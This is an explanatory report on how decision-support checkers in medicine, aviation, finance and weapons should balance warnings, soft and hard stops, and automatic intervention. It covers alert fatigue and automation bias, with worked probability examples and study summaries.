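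The hospitals' ethics board was at first so sure of the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. It later stopped the trial early to protect the patients whose clinicians received the alert. One patient had received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient had never received it as a preventive. Two others had gone without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

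These four were about one in thirteen of the 52 patients involved in the alerts. That is a high rate for a safety measure, but nobody knows whether the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers did not count the bleeds it prevented. The wording may have been part of the problem. The alert told people ordering the antibiotic to call the pharmacy if the need was urgent, but it told people ordering warfarin only to stop the antibiotic first. Two of the four problems were delays to warfarin. Strom concluded, as HCPLive reports, that hospitals should use such alerts "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, being prescribed to a pregnant woman.

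Most of the studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed found that hard stops improved the outcomes they targeted. But the review counted as hard some stops that users could clear by filling in a form, which this report defines as soft stops. It also found that people work around hard stops. In one study, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy note template because it contained a hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. False data can do more harm than a single bad order, because the checker and the next doctor both depend on the record. None of the reviewed studies compared the harms of hard stops with those of soft stops.

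Several newer studies concern tests for *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea but also lives harmlessly in some people. Sensitive tests cannot distinguish illness from harmless carriage, so unnecessary testing leads to unnecessary antibiotics. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a group of five hospitals where doctors could get past a hard stop by consulting the medical director of infection prevention. Unnecessary tests and the recorded rate of infection both fell, and nobody reported harm from a delayed test. A study of 15 American hospitals also found less testing when software stopped orders for patients who had recently had the test or taken laxatives, according to ACP Gastroenterology's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022). Duke University's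 health system went further and required administrative approval for every test after a patient's third day in the hospital. Healio's *Test restrictions more effective than EHR-based support at reducing C. difficile testing* (2021) reports that this reduced testing more than on-screen support did.

These results are encouraging but easy to overinterpret. Hospitals that test less will record fewer infections even if just as many patients are ill, and one of Duke's aims was to lower its publicly reported rates. The lack of reported harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since Strom and colleagues found their four cases by searching for delays every month. Other research on alerts has similar problems. Only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* accounted for seasonal influences. Still, it makes sense that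 a hard stop would work better for a test than for warfarin, because waiting a few hours for a test is usually less dangerous than going days without a needed drug.

Hard stops are easiest to justify when the error lies far outside the normal range. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard stop that cancelled any basket above a certain total value, which was $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such limit, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped the entire order. A $4 billion limit is about 70 times the sale the trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one entered, so it could have caught the mistake while almost never blocking a real trade. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock, but the intended basket averaged about $170,000 per stock, and hundreds of the mistaken orders were below the limit. Within two weeks of the mistake, the firm cut that limit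 to $250 million and gave London the $4 billion limit on baskets.

### When a hard stop is worth more than a soft one

A rough calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let p be the checker's positive predictive value, h the heeding rate, and w the share of false alarms after which people give up a right decision. Let L be the harm from an error that goes through and D the harm from blocking a right decision.

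With a soft stop, the expected harm per objection is p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)wD. With a hard stop that nobody can lift, it is (1 − p)D. The hard stop is therefore better when

p(1 − h)L > (1 − p)(1 − w)D.

A hard stop, which people can't override, is better than a soft stop when the errors people would have pushed through a soft stop do more harm than blocking the right decisions they would have defended. Suppose people accept half of the checker's correct objections and a tenth of its false ones. If half of the objections are correct, a hard stop is better when an error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If only one objection in ten is correct, the error has to be more than 16 times as harmful.

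A block is easier to justify if a second person can lift it, because a wrongful block then only causes a delay. How much this helps depends on whether that person is available at three in the morning and whether they examine the case or approve whatever comes in.

### Automatic intervention

Some errors leave someone no time to answer an objection. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a training flight on which a student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 at more than 8 G. The jet dropped from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. With less than four seconds left, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed on its own.

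The software responsible was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, puts it into a 5 G climb and hands back control once the path is safe.

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. It must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, and it must leave pilots free to fly low, keep close formation and attack targets on the ground. A fighter on a low-level mission is always a few seconds from the terrain, so a system that intervened early would interfere constantly. It therefore acts "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory,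 which developed it with Lockheed Martin.

Waiting makes the system more accurate. A steep dive may be deliberate, but a pilot who is still diving when recovery is barely possible has almost certainly fainted, become disoriented or lost track of the ground, so the software no longer needs to infer the pilot's intent. But waiting also leaves no margin for error, because a mistake in the map or the predicted path could make the recovery too late. Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560.

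By 2016, the Air Force had credited the system with saving four pilots. Later counts, both undated, are 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system was still in service in May 2026, according to Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Individual saves are convincing evidence, since an unconscious pilot cannot pull out of a dive. But these counts don't show how often the system intervened needlessly or too late. Pete Mapes, the pilot and physician whose review revived the program after 2003, had dismissed an earlier study on similar grounds, saying it "did not have denominators".

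MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two fatal crashes, took control from pilots who were conscious and flying normally. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to stalling. The pilots could counteract it, but it kept reactivating, more than 20 times on the first fatal flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew on that flight did not know what was pushing the nose down. Pilots received instructions before the second crash, but that crew lost control too.

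The contrast with Auto GCAS suggests that software should intervene automatically only when independent measurements agree, and that the person should know it exists and how to stop it. Designers also have to limit the total effect as well as each single action. Each activation of MCAS moved the stabilizer a limited amount, but repeated activations moved it far more than the pilots could counteract. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.

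Other safety systems do not take control. Collision-avoidance equipment on most airliners, for example, instructs the pilots to climb or descend, but the pilots must carry out the instruction themselves and do not always do so.

### A weapon that may only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a hard stop for military strikes. A human chooses the target and launches the weapon. On the way to the target, the weapon's AI looks for signs of protected people or objects that were missing from the targeting data, such as a Red Cross symbol, a signal of surrender, or the stored location of a hospital or school. If it finds one, it aborts the strike and logs the decision, but it never selects a target itself.

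Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with the ethical governor, a more ambitious design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. The governor would assess whether an attack is permissible overall, including whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. Galliott and Scholz argue that a short list of things never to hit requires much less interpretation, so it should make fewer errors and be possible with existing technology. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which discusses the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, likewise argues that protective symbols are easy to recognize when painted large on a roof.

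One worry is that fighters will paint red crosses on their ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal and that armies can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They add that the weapon would respond only to unexpected protected objects, so planners could presumably still attack a site they know is falsely marked. But the same provision would let them knowingly attack a real hospital, so the check can prevent mistakes but not deliberate crimes.

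An enemy might also fool the image recognition. Researchers had shown that marks resembling ordinary wear could make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Galliott and Scholz cite a later experiment in which software had to find the sign in a scene before reading it, and it read the sign correctly every time. They say more research is needed. They propose publishing the code and image data so that everyone can test them, though this would also help attackers.

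Some protected people carry no symbol. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects to Arkin's governor because it takes context to recognize that a soldier who has laid down arms is protected and a civilian who joins the fighting is not. This objection has little force against a check for symbols and coordinates, but it has more against a check for surrender, because the AI has to infer surrender from behavior.

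The owner of a weapon could also remove the check. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), a similar proposal for guns, answers that designers could build the check into tamper-proof hardware, but concedes that the challenge is real. And the check could make people careless. Galliott and Scholz list complacency as a possible consequence in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020). If planners come to expect the weapon to spot hospitals, an unmarked hospital may be in more danger than before.

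The main argument for letting a weapon abort strikes is that an army can often repeat a strike that was wrongly aborted, but cannot undo one that hit a hospital. This argument is weaker when soldiers under fire depend on the strike, because they may not survive until the next attempt. Galliott and Scholz report no tests of such a weapon, so nobody can yet say how often it would abort a strike wrongly or fail to abort one that it should.

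### Choosing the degree of force

The table sets out the conditions that favor each degree of force.

| | Flag | Soft stop | Hard stop | Automatic intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can people undo the error? | Yes, easily | Yes, at some cost | No, or only at great cost | No |
| Time before the harm | Long enough for someone to notice the flag and act | Long enough to read and answer a message | Long enough to reach a colleague | Seconds, or the person cannot respond |
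| Accuracy of the checker | Modest | Good enough that reading each objection is worthwhile | Very high, or the error is far outside the normal range | Almost perfect at the moment it acts, with independent sensors in agreement |
| Cost of delaying a right decision | Can be high, because a flag delays nothing | Can be high, if the person can go ahead within seconds | Must be low, or a colleague must be able to lift the stop quickly | Must be low, with control returning within seconds |
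| Role of a second person | Receives flags that the first person may ignore | Reviews overrides afterward | Lifts wrongful stops at any hour | None, so the person in control needs a way to cancel |

These conditions often conflict. A severe bleed may be impossible to undo, which favors a hard stop on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic, but some patients urgently need both drugs. Before choosing a hard stop, the hospital should find out how quickly a pharmacist answers the telephone at night. If it takes an hour, a soft stop that also alerts the pharmacist may be safer.

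The same checker can also respond more or less strongly to the same kind of error, depending on the likely harm. If a patient's record lists a life-threatening reaction to penicillin, the checker could block an order for amoxicillin but let a pharmacist override the block. If the record lists only an upset stomach, a flag is enough.

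## How often the checker should warn

Every warning takes time to read, and pointless ones add to alert fatigue, so whoever sets up a checker has to decide how likely an error must be before the software flags it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the doctors at a hospital write 10,000 drug orders, of which 100 are harmful. The checker has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the harmful orders and misses 10. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless orders. The doctors see 585 flags, and only about 15% of them are correct.

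The table compares this hospital with one where harmful orders are ten times rarer.

| | 100 harmful orders in 10,000 | 10 harmful orders in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 1.8% |
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| Share of silences that are correct | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Both hospitals use the same software, and they get about the same number of false alarms because nearly all orders at both are harmless. So if doctors get better at prescribing, perhaps thanks to the checker, a smaller share of its flags will be correct.

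Raising the sensitivity would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If the checker at the first hospital caught all 100 harmful orders, 17% of its flags would be correct, up from 15%. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99% instead would increase the share to 48%. At the second hospital, the checker would need a specificity of 99.5% to reach 15%.

### When a warning is worth the interruption

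A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth giving. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, a the chance that the person heeds a correct flag, L the harm avoided if they do, and c the cost of one interruption. A flag prevents harm only if the decision is wrong and the person heeds the flag, so its expected benefit is p × a × L. The checker should warn when

p × a × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (a × L).

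Suppose a harmful order is 100 times as bad as an interruption, so that L = 100 and c = 1. If doctors heed half of the correct flags, the checker should warn whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. If they heed only a tenth, the threshold rises to 10%.

At the first hospital, the flags are worthwhile even if doctors heed only a tenth of the correct ones. They would then prevent nine harmful orders, a benefit equal to avoiding 900 interruptions, while causing 585. At the second hospital, the flags are not worthwhile even if doctors heed half of the correct ones, because they would prevent 4.5 harmful orders, equal to avoiding 450 interruptions, while causing about 509.

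These are averages, and a checker that can estimate p and L for each order should apply the rule order by order. If doctors heed half of such flags, a possibly fatal overdose with L = 10,000 deserves a warning at a chance of 0.02%. The rule also leaves out the harm done when someone abandons a right decision because of a false alarm. If that happens after a share w of false alarms and does harm D each time, c in the rule becomes c + (1 − p)wD.

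The value of a depends on how often the checker has been wrong before. If false alarms reduce a from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%, and flags on orders with a chance of error between 2% and 10% now do more harm than good. If the checker keeps raising those flags, a may fall further.

Following the rule can therefore add flags that do more harm than good. Suppose the first hospital adds a check that raises 100 more flags, three of them correct, and doctors heed 45% of correct flags. The new flags avoid harm worth 135 and add a burden of 100, so they seem worthwhile. But if they caused the heeding rate to fall from 50% to 45%, doctors now ignore 4.5 more of the original correct flags, a loss of 450. A department that proposes a new alert will rarely notice this loss, because most of those ignored flags come from other departments' alerts.

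### Whether false alarms make people ignore true ones

Alert fatigue that results from false alarms is also known as the "cry wolf" effect. Laboratory experiments support it, with an important exception.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarizes two early results. Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues found that most people's response rate was close to the share of alarms that were correct, a pattern called probability matching. This is a poor strategy when all alarms look alike. If 75% of alarms are correct, responding to a random 75% of them is the right choice 62.5% of the time, while responding to all of them is right 75% of the time.

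Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also doing other work. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct. In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct, most participants left many of them unanswered. In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data, which took time away from their other work, and this cry-wolf effect became much smaller. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but the result depended on how much other work people had.

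The students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues could also check by reading the gauge themselves. The group whose alarm was prone to false alarms still reported 93% of the real failures and went along with only 35% of the false alarms.

This suggests that hospital alerts should show their evidence. A doctor can quickly assess "Penicillin allergy: upset stomach, 2006", but has to search the record if the alert says only "allergy conflict". Even a clear alert may fail on a busy ward, though. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a larger loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses with the most alerts may also have had the most other work, so the alerts may not have caused the difference.

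### A field test in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers use software that warns them when two aircraft may come too close. Some accident reports have partly blamed collisions on the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in the records of 495 alerts from real operations. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

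Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them later. The controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert appeared. The researchers concluded that the software needed no substantial change.

This is good evidence that frequent false alarms do not always make people ignore true ones, but it is weaker evidence about medication alerts. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so they can judge an alert at once, like the participants who could check the data in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment. Even where false alerts were most common in the study, 42% of alerts were correct, nearly three times the share in the hospital example. When a conflict was hard to visualize, which is when a person most needs a checker,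 controllers complied less with the alerts and relied more on the absence of an alert.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports and 44% of those for aircraft near airports were unnecessary. They judged this by how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so an alert about a real conflict could count as unnecessary if the controller had already dealt with it. A hospital checker could avoid some alerts of this kind by first looking at the doctor's other orders. For example, if a doctor prescribes two interacting drugs and also orders the blood test that would detect the problem, the checker doesn't need to warn the doctor to monitor the patient.

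### How ground proximity warning improved

If a checker's information stays the same, raising its threshold for warning reduces false alarms but increases misses. Better information can reduce both, as it did for the equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring this equipment on airliners in 1974. The early version measured the distance to the ground directly below the aircraft, so it gave too little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. It also gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots lost confidence in it, and its supporters feared that crews would ignore real warnings, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1993), a letter from the US accident investigation agency. Changes to the warning logic later eliminated nearly all of the unnecessary warnings.

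Even with those faults, the early version may have saved lives. Fatal crashes of large passenger aircraft into terrain fell from about 3.5 a year to two in the mid-1970s, according to *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, a guide from the US National Business Aviation Association. An enhanced version, introduced in 1996, uses GPS to locate the aircraft and a worldwide database of terrain and obstacles to check for hazards ahead. The database also includes airports, so the software can better distinguish a normal landing from a descent toward a hillside.

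Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who developed both versions, reported that aircraft with current software, a current database and a direct GPS feed had less than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights. But in *Indispensable Upgrades* (2008), he also complained that many airlines had never updated the database and that more than half of the large jets with the system lacked the direct GPS feed. Outdated equipment caused misses as well as false alarms. In 2006, an airliner struck power lines about 1,200 meters short of the runway without any warning. Current software and GPS would have given the crew more than 30 seconds' notice.

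At about that time, the British regulator found that false terrain warnings outnumbered genuine ones by seven to one, FlightGlobal reported. About one warning in eight was correct, a slightly worse rate than that of the checker in the hospital example. But British crews could expect only about 26 warnings per million flights. A pilot who made 500 flights a year would get one about every 77 years, while a doctor who wrote 50 orders a day at the first hospital would see about three flags a day, most of them false.

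Positive predictive value alone is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms people will tolerate. A pilot loses little time to false warnings over a career, and a genuine warning may save everyone on board. The regulator still worried that false warnings would slow crews' reactions to real ones, and Bateman agreed that even one false alert damaged the system's credibility.

### Deliberate silence near the ground

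Designers sometimes switch off warnings in conditions where most of them would be false. The collision-avoidance equipment on airliners can issue a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend that pilots must follow immediately. It does not issue these below 900 feet when the aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing.

The reason dates from the equipment's early years, when aircraft waiting to take off triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could prevent many of these false alarms. But nobody adjusted the altitude limits, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

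That report concerns a collision on the night of January 29, 2025, between an Army helicopter and a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people aboard both aircraft were killed. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. Their airline had trained them not to maneuver on that warning alone, and they were busy with the landing. The two aircraft kept converging, but the jet was below 900 feet, so the equipment issued no resolution advisory. The NTSB concluded that the equipment had worked as designed but was ineffective. The crew would probably have followed a resolution advisory, which might have prevented the collision.

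The missing advisory was one of many failures. The helicopter's route could leave as little as 75 feet of vertical separation from landing aircraft, and controllers routinely relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airplanes.

Investigators also simulated the accident with a newer collision-avoidance system. With the existing altitude limits, it warned of traffic eight seconds earlier but still issued no resolution advisory. When the investigators allowed resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The NTSB recommended that the FAA study whether to lower the limits. In a NASA study, all 12 pilots who discussed the question wanted the limits changed, although several said they lacked the information to recommend new ones.

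The simulation replays a flight that ended in a collision, so it shows the benefit of a lower limit but not the drawbacks. Around Reagan National, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between late 2021 and the end of 2024, without colliding. Issuing resolution advisories in many such encounters would disrupt landings, and crews might start to doubt the advisories. The newer system should reduce this problem, since FAA studies found that it issues 65% fewer alerts overall. Whether a lower limit is worthwhile depends on how many of the remaining alerts would occur close to the ground.

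When a hospital turns off an alert, the alert may stay off after the reason for silencing it no longer applies. The hospital can record the reason for each silenced alert and review the decision whenever the software or its data improve.

The control tower's conflict alert sounded before the collision, and the controller responded about six seconds later. Alerts were common there and could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance and warns that they may desensitize controllers. But the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when this alert began, so the delay is not clear evidence of desensitization.

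The tower's software used the same signal for every conflict, however serious, and the NTSB recommended signals that vary with severity. A medication checker could list the less important flags at the side of the screen instead of interrupting the doctor. This would lower the flags' cost c, so more of them would be worth showing.

### Filtering medication alerts

Many medication alerts are false because the checker does not use information already in the patient's record. Clinicians override more than 90% of drug-allergy alerts in hospitals, according to the review *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026).

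To reduce false alerts, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) proposes looking for evidence that the patient has tolerated the drug before. If the record lists a penicillin allergy but also shows a later course of amoxicillin without a reaction, the software could suppress the alert. The order matters because people can develop an allergy to a drug they once tolerated. Large language models might help by reading doctors' notes about past reactions, but the paper found no study testing them on this task.

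Other systems use machine learning to flag orders that look unusual for the patient. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025), a system called MedGuard raised alerts on about 10,000 of 438,596 prescriptions (2.28%), and prescribers accepted 56.55% of the alerts. This high acceptance rate overstates how many prescribing errors were prevented, because some accepted alerts only led the doctor to add a missing diagnosis to the record.

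The largest reported reduction in alerts comes from Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which compared MedAware, a machine-learning system, with its older rule-based software. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts, and that these were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes.

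The last figure probably means changes per alert. In an earlier study on a hospital ward, MedAware raised alerts on 0.4% of orders, and 43% of those alerts led to a change, or about 17 changes per 10,000 orders. A system with 100 times as many alerts, each one-eighth as likely to lead to a change, would produce about 215. On this reading, MedAware produced 99% fewer alerts but also about 92% fewer prescribing changes. Many of the missing changes may have been trivial, but some might have prevented harm.

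MedAware can also catch errors that older software misses. At two medical centers in Boston, the existing system would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample to be clinically valid. A hospital might therefore do better to add such a system and remove only its worst old rules than to replace them all.

The 10,000-order example shows when a filter helps despite removing some correct flags. Suppose it removes 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags. Doctors then see 81 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so 45% of flags are correct instead of 15%. If this raises the heeding rate from 10% to 30%, the checker prevents about 24 harmful orders instead of nine. If the heeding rate stays at 10%, the checker prevents only eight, although doctors save time. In general, a filter that removes a share m of the correct flags prevents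 more errors only if the heeding rate rises by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − m), which is about 1.11 here.

Training the filter on clinicians' past responses is a convenient way to teach it which alerts to remove, but the 2026 allergy study warns that this may perpetuate poor decisions. If doctors habitually dismiss a correct warning, the filter will learn to suppress it, and they will no longer have the chance to act on it.

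Acceptance rates can't reveal this problem, because nobody responds to an alert that never appears. A hospital can instead keep the old rules running in the background and ask pharmacists to review a random sample of the suppressed alerts. The sample has to be large. If pharmacists review 300 and find no harmful order, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If the filter suppresses 4,000 alerts per 10,000 orders, up to 40 harmful orders could go through without a warning.

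## How people come to rely on the checker's silence

A harmful order that the checker misses reaches the patient only if the doctor misses it too. The calculations so far have treated the doctor's error rate as fixed, but it may rise with a checker in place. The main danger is that people treat the checker's silence as approval and look less carefully themselves, since a veto-only checker gives them no wrong answer to copy.

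### Why silence looks like approval

Relying on the checker's silence is understandable. In the example of 10,000 drug orders, 100 of them harmful, about 99.9% of the orders the checker let through were safe. A doctor who stopped rechecking those orders would save time every day. But at 50 orders a day, a harmful one would get past the checker about every 20 days, and the doctor might never find out.

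But the 99.9% depends partly on doctors being careful enough that only 1% of their orders are harmful. If they leave the checking to the software and that rate rises to 3%, the software misses 30 harmful orders instead of 10, and the share of silences that are wrong triples.

### What people miss when the aid is quiet

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the standard experiment on this. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, following a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that was meant to announce each event and display the correct response. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always accurate, and told the aided group that the aid was not.

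Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided group also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted them.

These students underestimated the aid. According to Skitka's full report to NASA, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

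According to the abstract of the published paper, the unaided students performed better, but their overall scores in the NASA report were lower. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. The aid prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about six. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how serious the errors it prevented were compared with those it caused.

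Skitka's aid announced events before the students responded, so it was more a prompter than a checker. The prescribing software built by Lyell and colleagues was a checker, because an alert appeared only after the student had entered a prescription. The 120 medical students worked through nine cases, each with one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Three cases had no checker. In another three, the checker caught the dangerous drug, and in the remaining three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

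| | No checker | Checker right | Checker wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students who missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students who left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference available on the same screen. Interruptions and longer cases did not change the result.

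One can estimate from these figures that if such a checker is right in half of cases, students miss slightly fewer dangerous drugs than with no checker (43% instead of 49%), but leave out so many safe ones that they make more mistakes in total. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the checker has to be right in more than about two-thirds of cases to reduce the total. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since people may rely more on a checker that is right more often. The students also had little experience of prescribing, and no real patient could come to harm.

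Experienced professionals show a similar effect. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 breast-screening clinicians 60 sets of mammograms, along with the marks that detection software had placed on them. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers had chosen many cancers that the software had missed. When the software had placed no marks on a cancer case, the clinicians recalled the woman for further tests 21% of the time. Nineteen other clinicians who read the same mammograms without the software recalled these women 46% of the time.

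The two groups were not randomized, because the researchers added the second one only after seeing the first group's surprisingly poor results. Some of the cancers were also probably invisible on the films, but the gap remained, at 33% against 54%, after the researchers excluded six of these. Few of the clinicians seem to have noticed how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought its marks were more useful than in an earlier trial, where it had missed far fewer cancers.

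That earlier trial was larger, and the standard analysis found that the software had no net effect on clinicians' accuracy. According to AuntMinnie's *CARS report*, a later analysis of the same data found that a missing mark made clinicians less likely to recall a woman. The software had helped in some cases and done harm in others, and these effects averaged out to zero.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have stopped searching too soon because there were no marks, while others saw something suspicious but took the missing mark as reassurance. More careful searching would help only the first group.

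### When there is an answer to copy

The errors look different when the AI gives its own answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram had a rating beside it that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

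| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI did not exist, so the study measures how radiologists respond to ratings they believe come from an AI, and its error rate shouldn't be carried over to clinical practice, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Dratsch and colleagues also didn't include mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the difference may be because the right ratings helped, not because the wrong ones did harm. Still, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the screen showed a wrong one. A checker that objected to a rating without proposing another could not have caused this particular error.

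An AI prediction can also reassure people, much as a checker's silence does. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Some saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, some saw notes from the AI highlighting relevant data, and others saw both or neither.

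AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants were 53–67% better at separating emergencies from other cases with the AI's most accurate predictions than with no AI, and 96–120% worse with its most misleading ones. A loss of 100% would mean that they no longer separated the two groups, and a larger loss means that they worried more about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies. The AI did badly on some cases that people handled easily without it.

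The notes did little to prevent this, even when the data they highlighted contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says this is because the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. When the AI misses a patient's deterioration, the bar is short, which looks to the nurse like a finding that the patient is well.

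### Telling people that the AI has no opinion

One possible solution is to have the AI indicate when it has nothing to contribute. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 American clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them, and each disease has its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three cases alone, then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each disease.

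The AI showed 125 of the clinicians every estimate, including wrong ones. For the other 134, the researchers hid all the wrong estimates and a few right ones, and displayed a message saying that the model was deferring to the clinician. Before starting, this group had to confirm that the AI's estimate might or might not indicate the disease, and that they should make their own assessment. The table covers only the diseases for which the researchers would hide the AI's estimate.

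| | Clinician alone | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate hidden, with a message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong estimates eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still failed to give needed treatments as often as when they saw a wrong estimate. They apparently took "no opinion" as a sign that the disease was absent, though the visible estimates for other diseases may instead have drawn their attention away.

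Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed, although it would not explain why unneeded treatments returned to their earlier level. Untreated disease rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by two points among those who had. Experience may teach people what an abstention means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

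A checker's silence is more ambiguous than an explicit abstention, because the doctor cannot tell whether the checker examined the order and found no problem or had no data to examine.

### The break-even point

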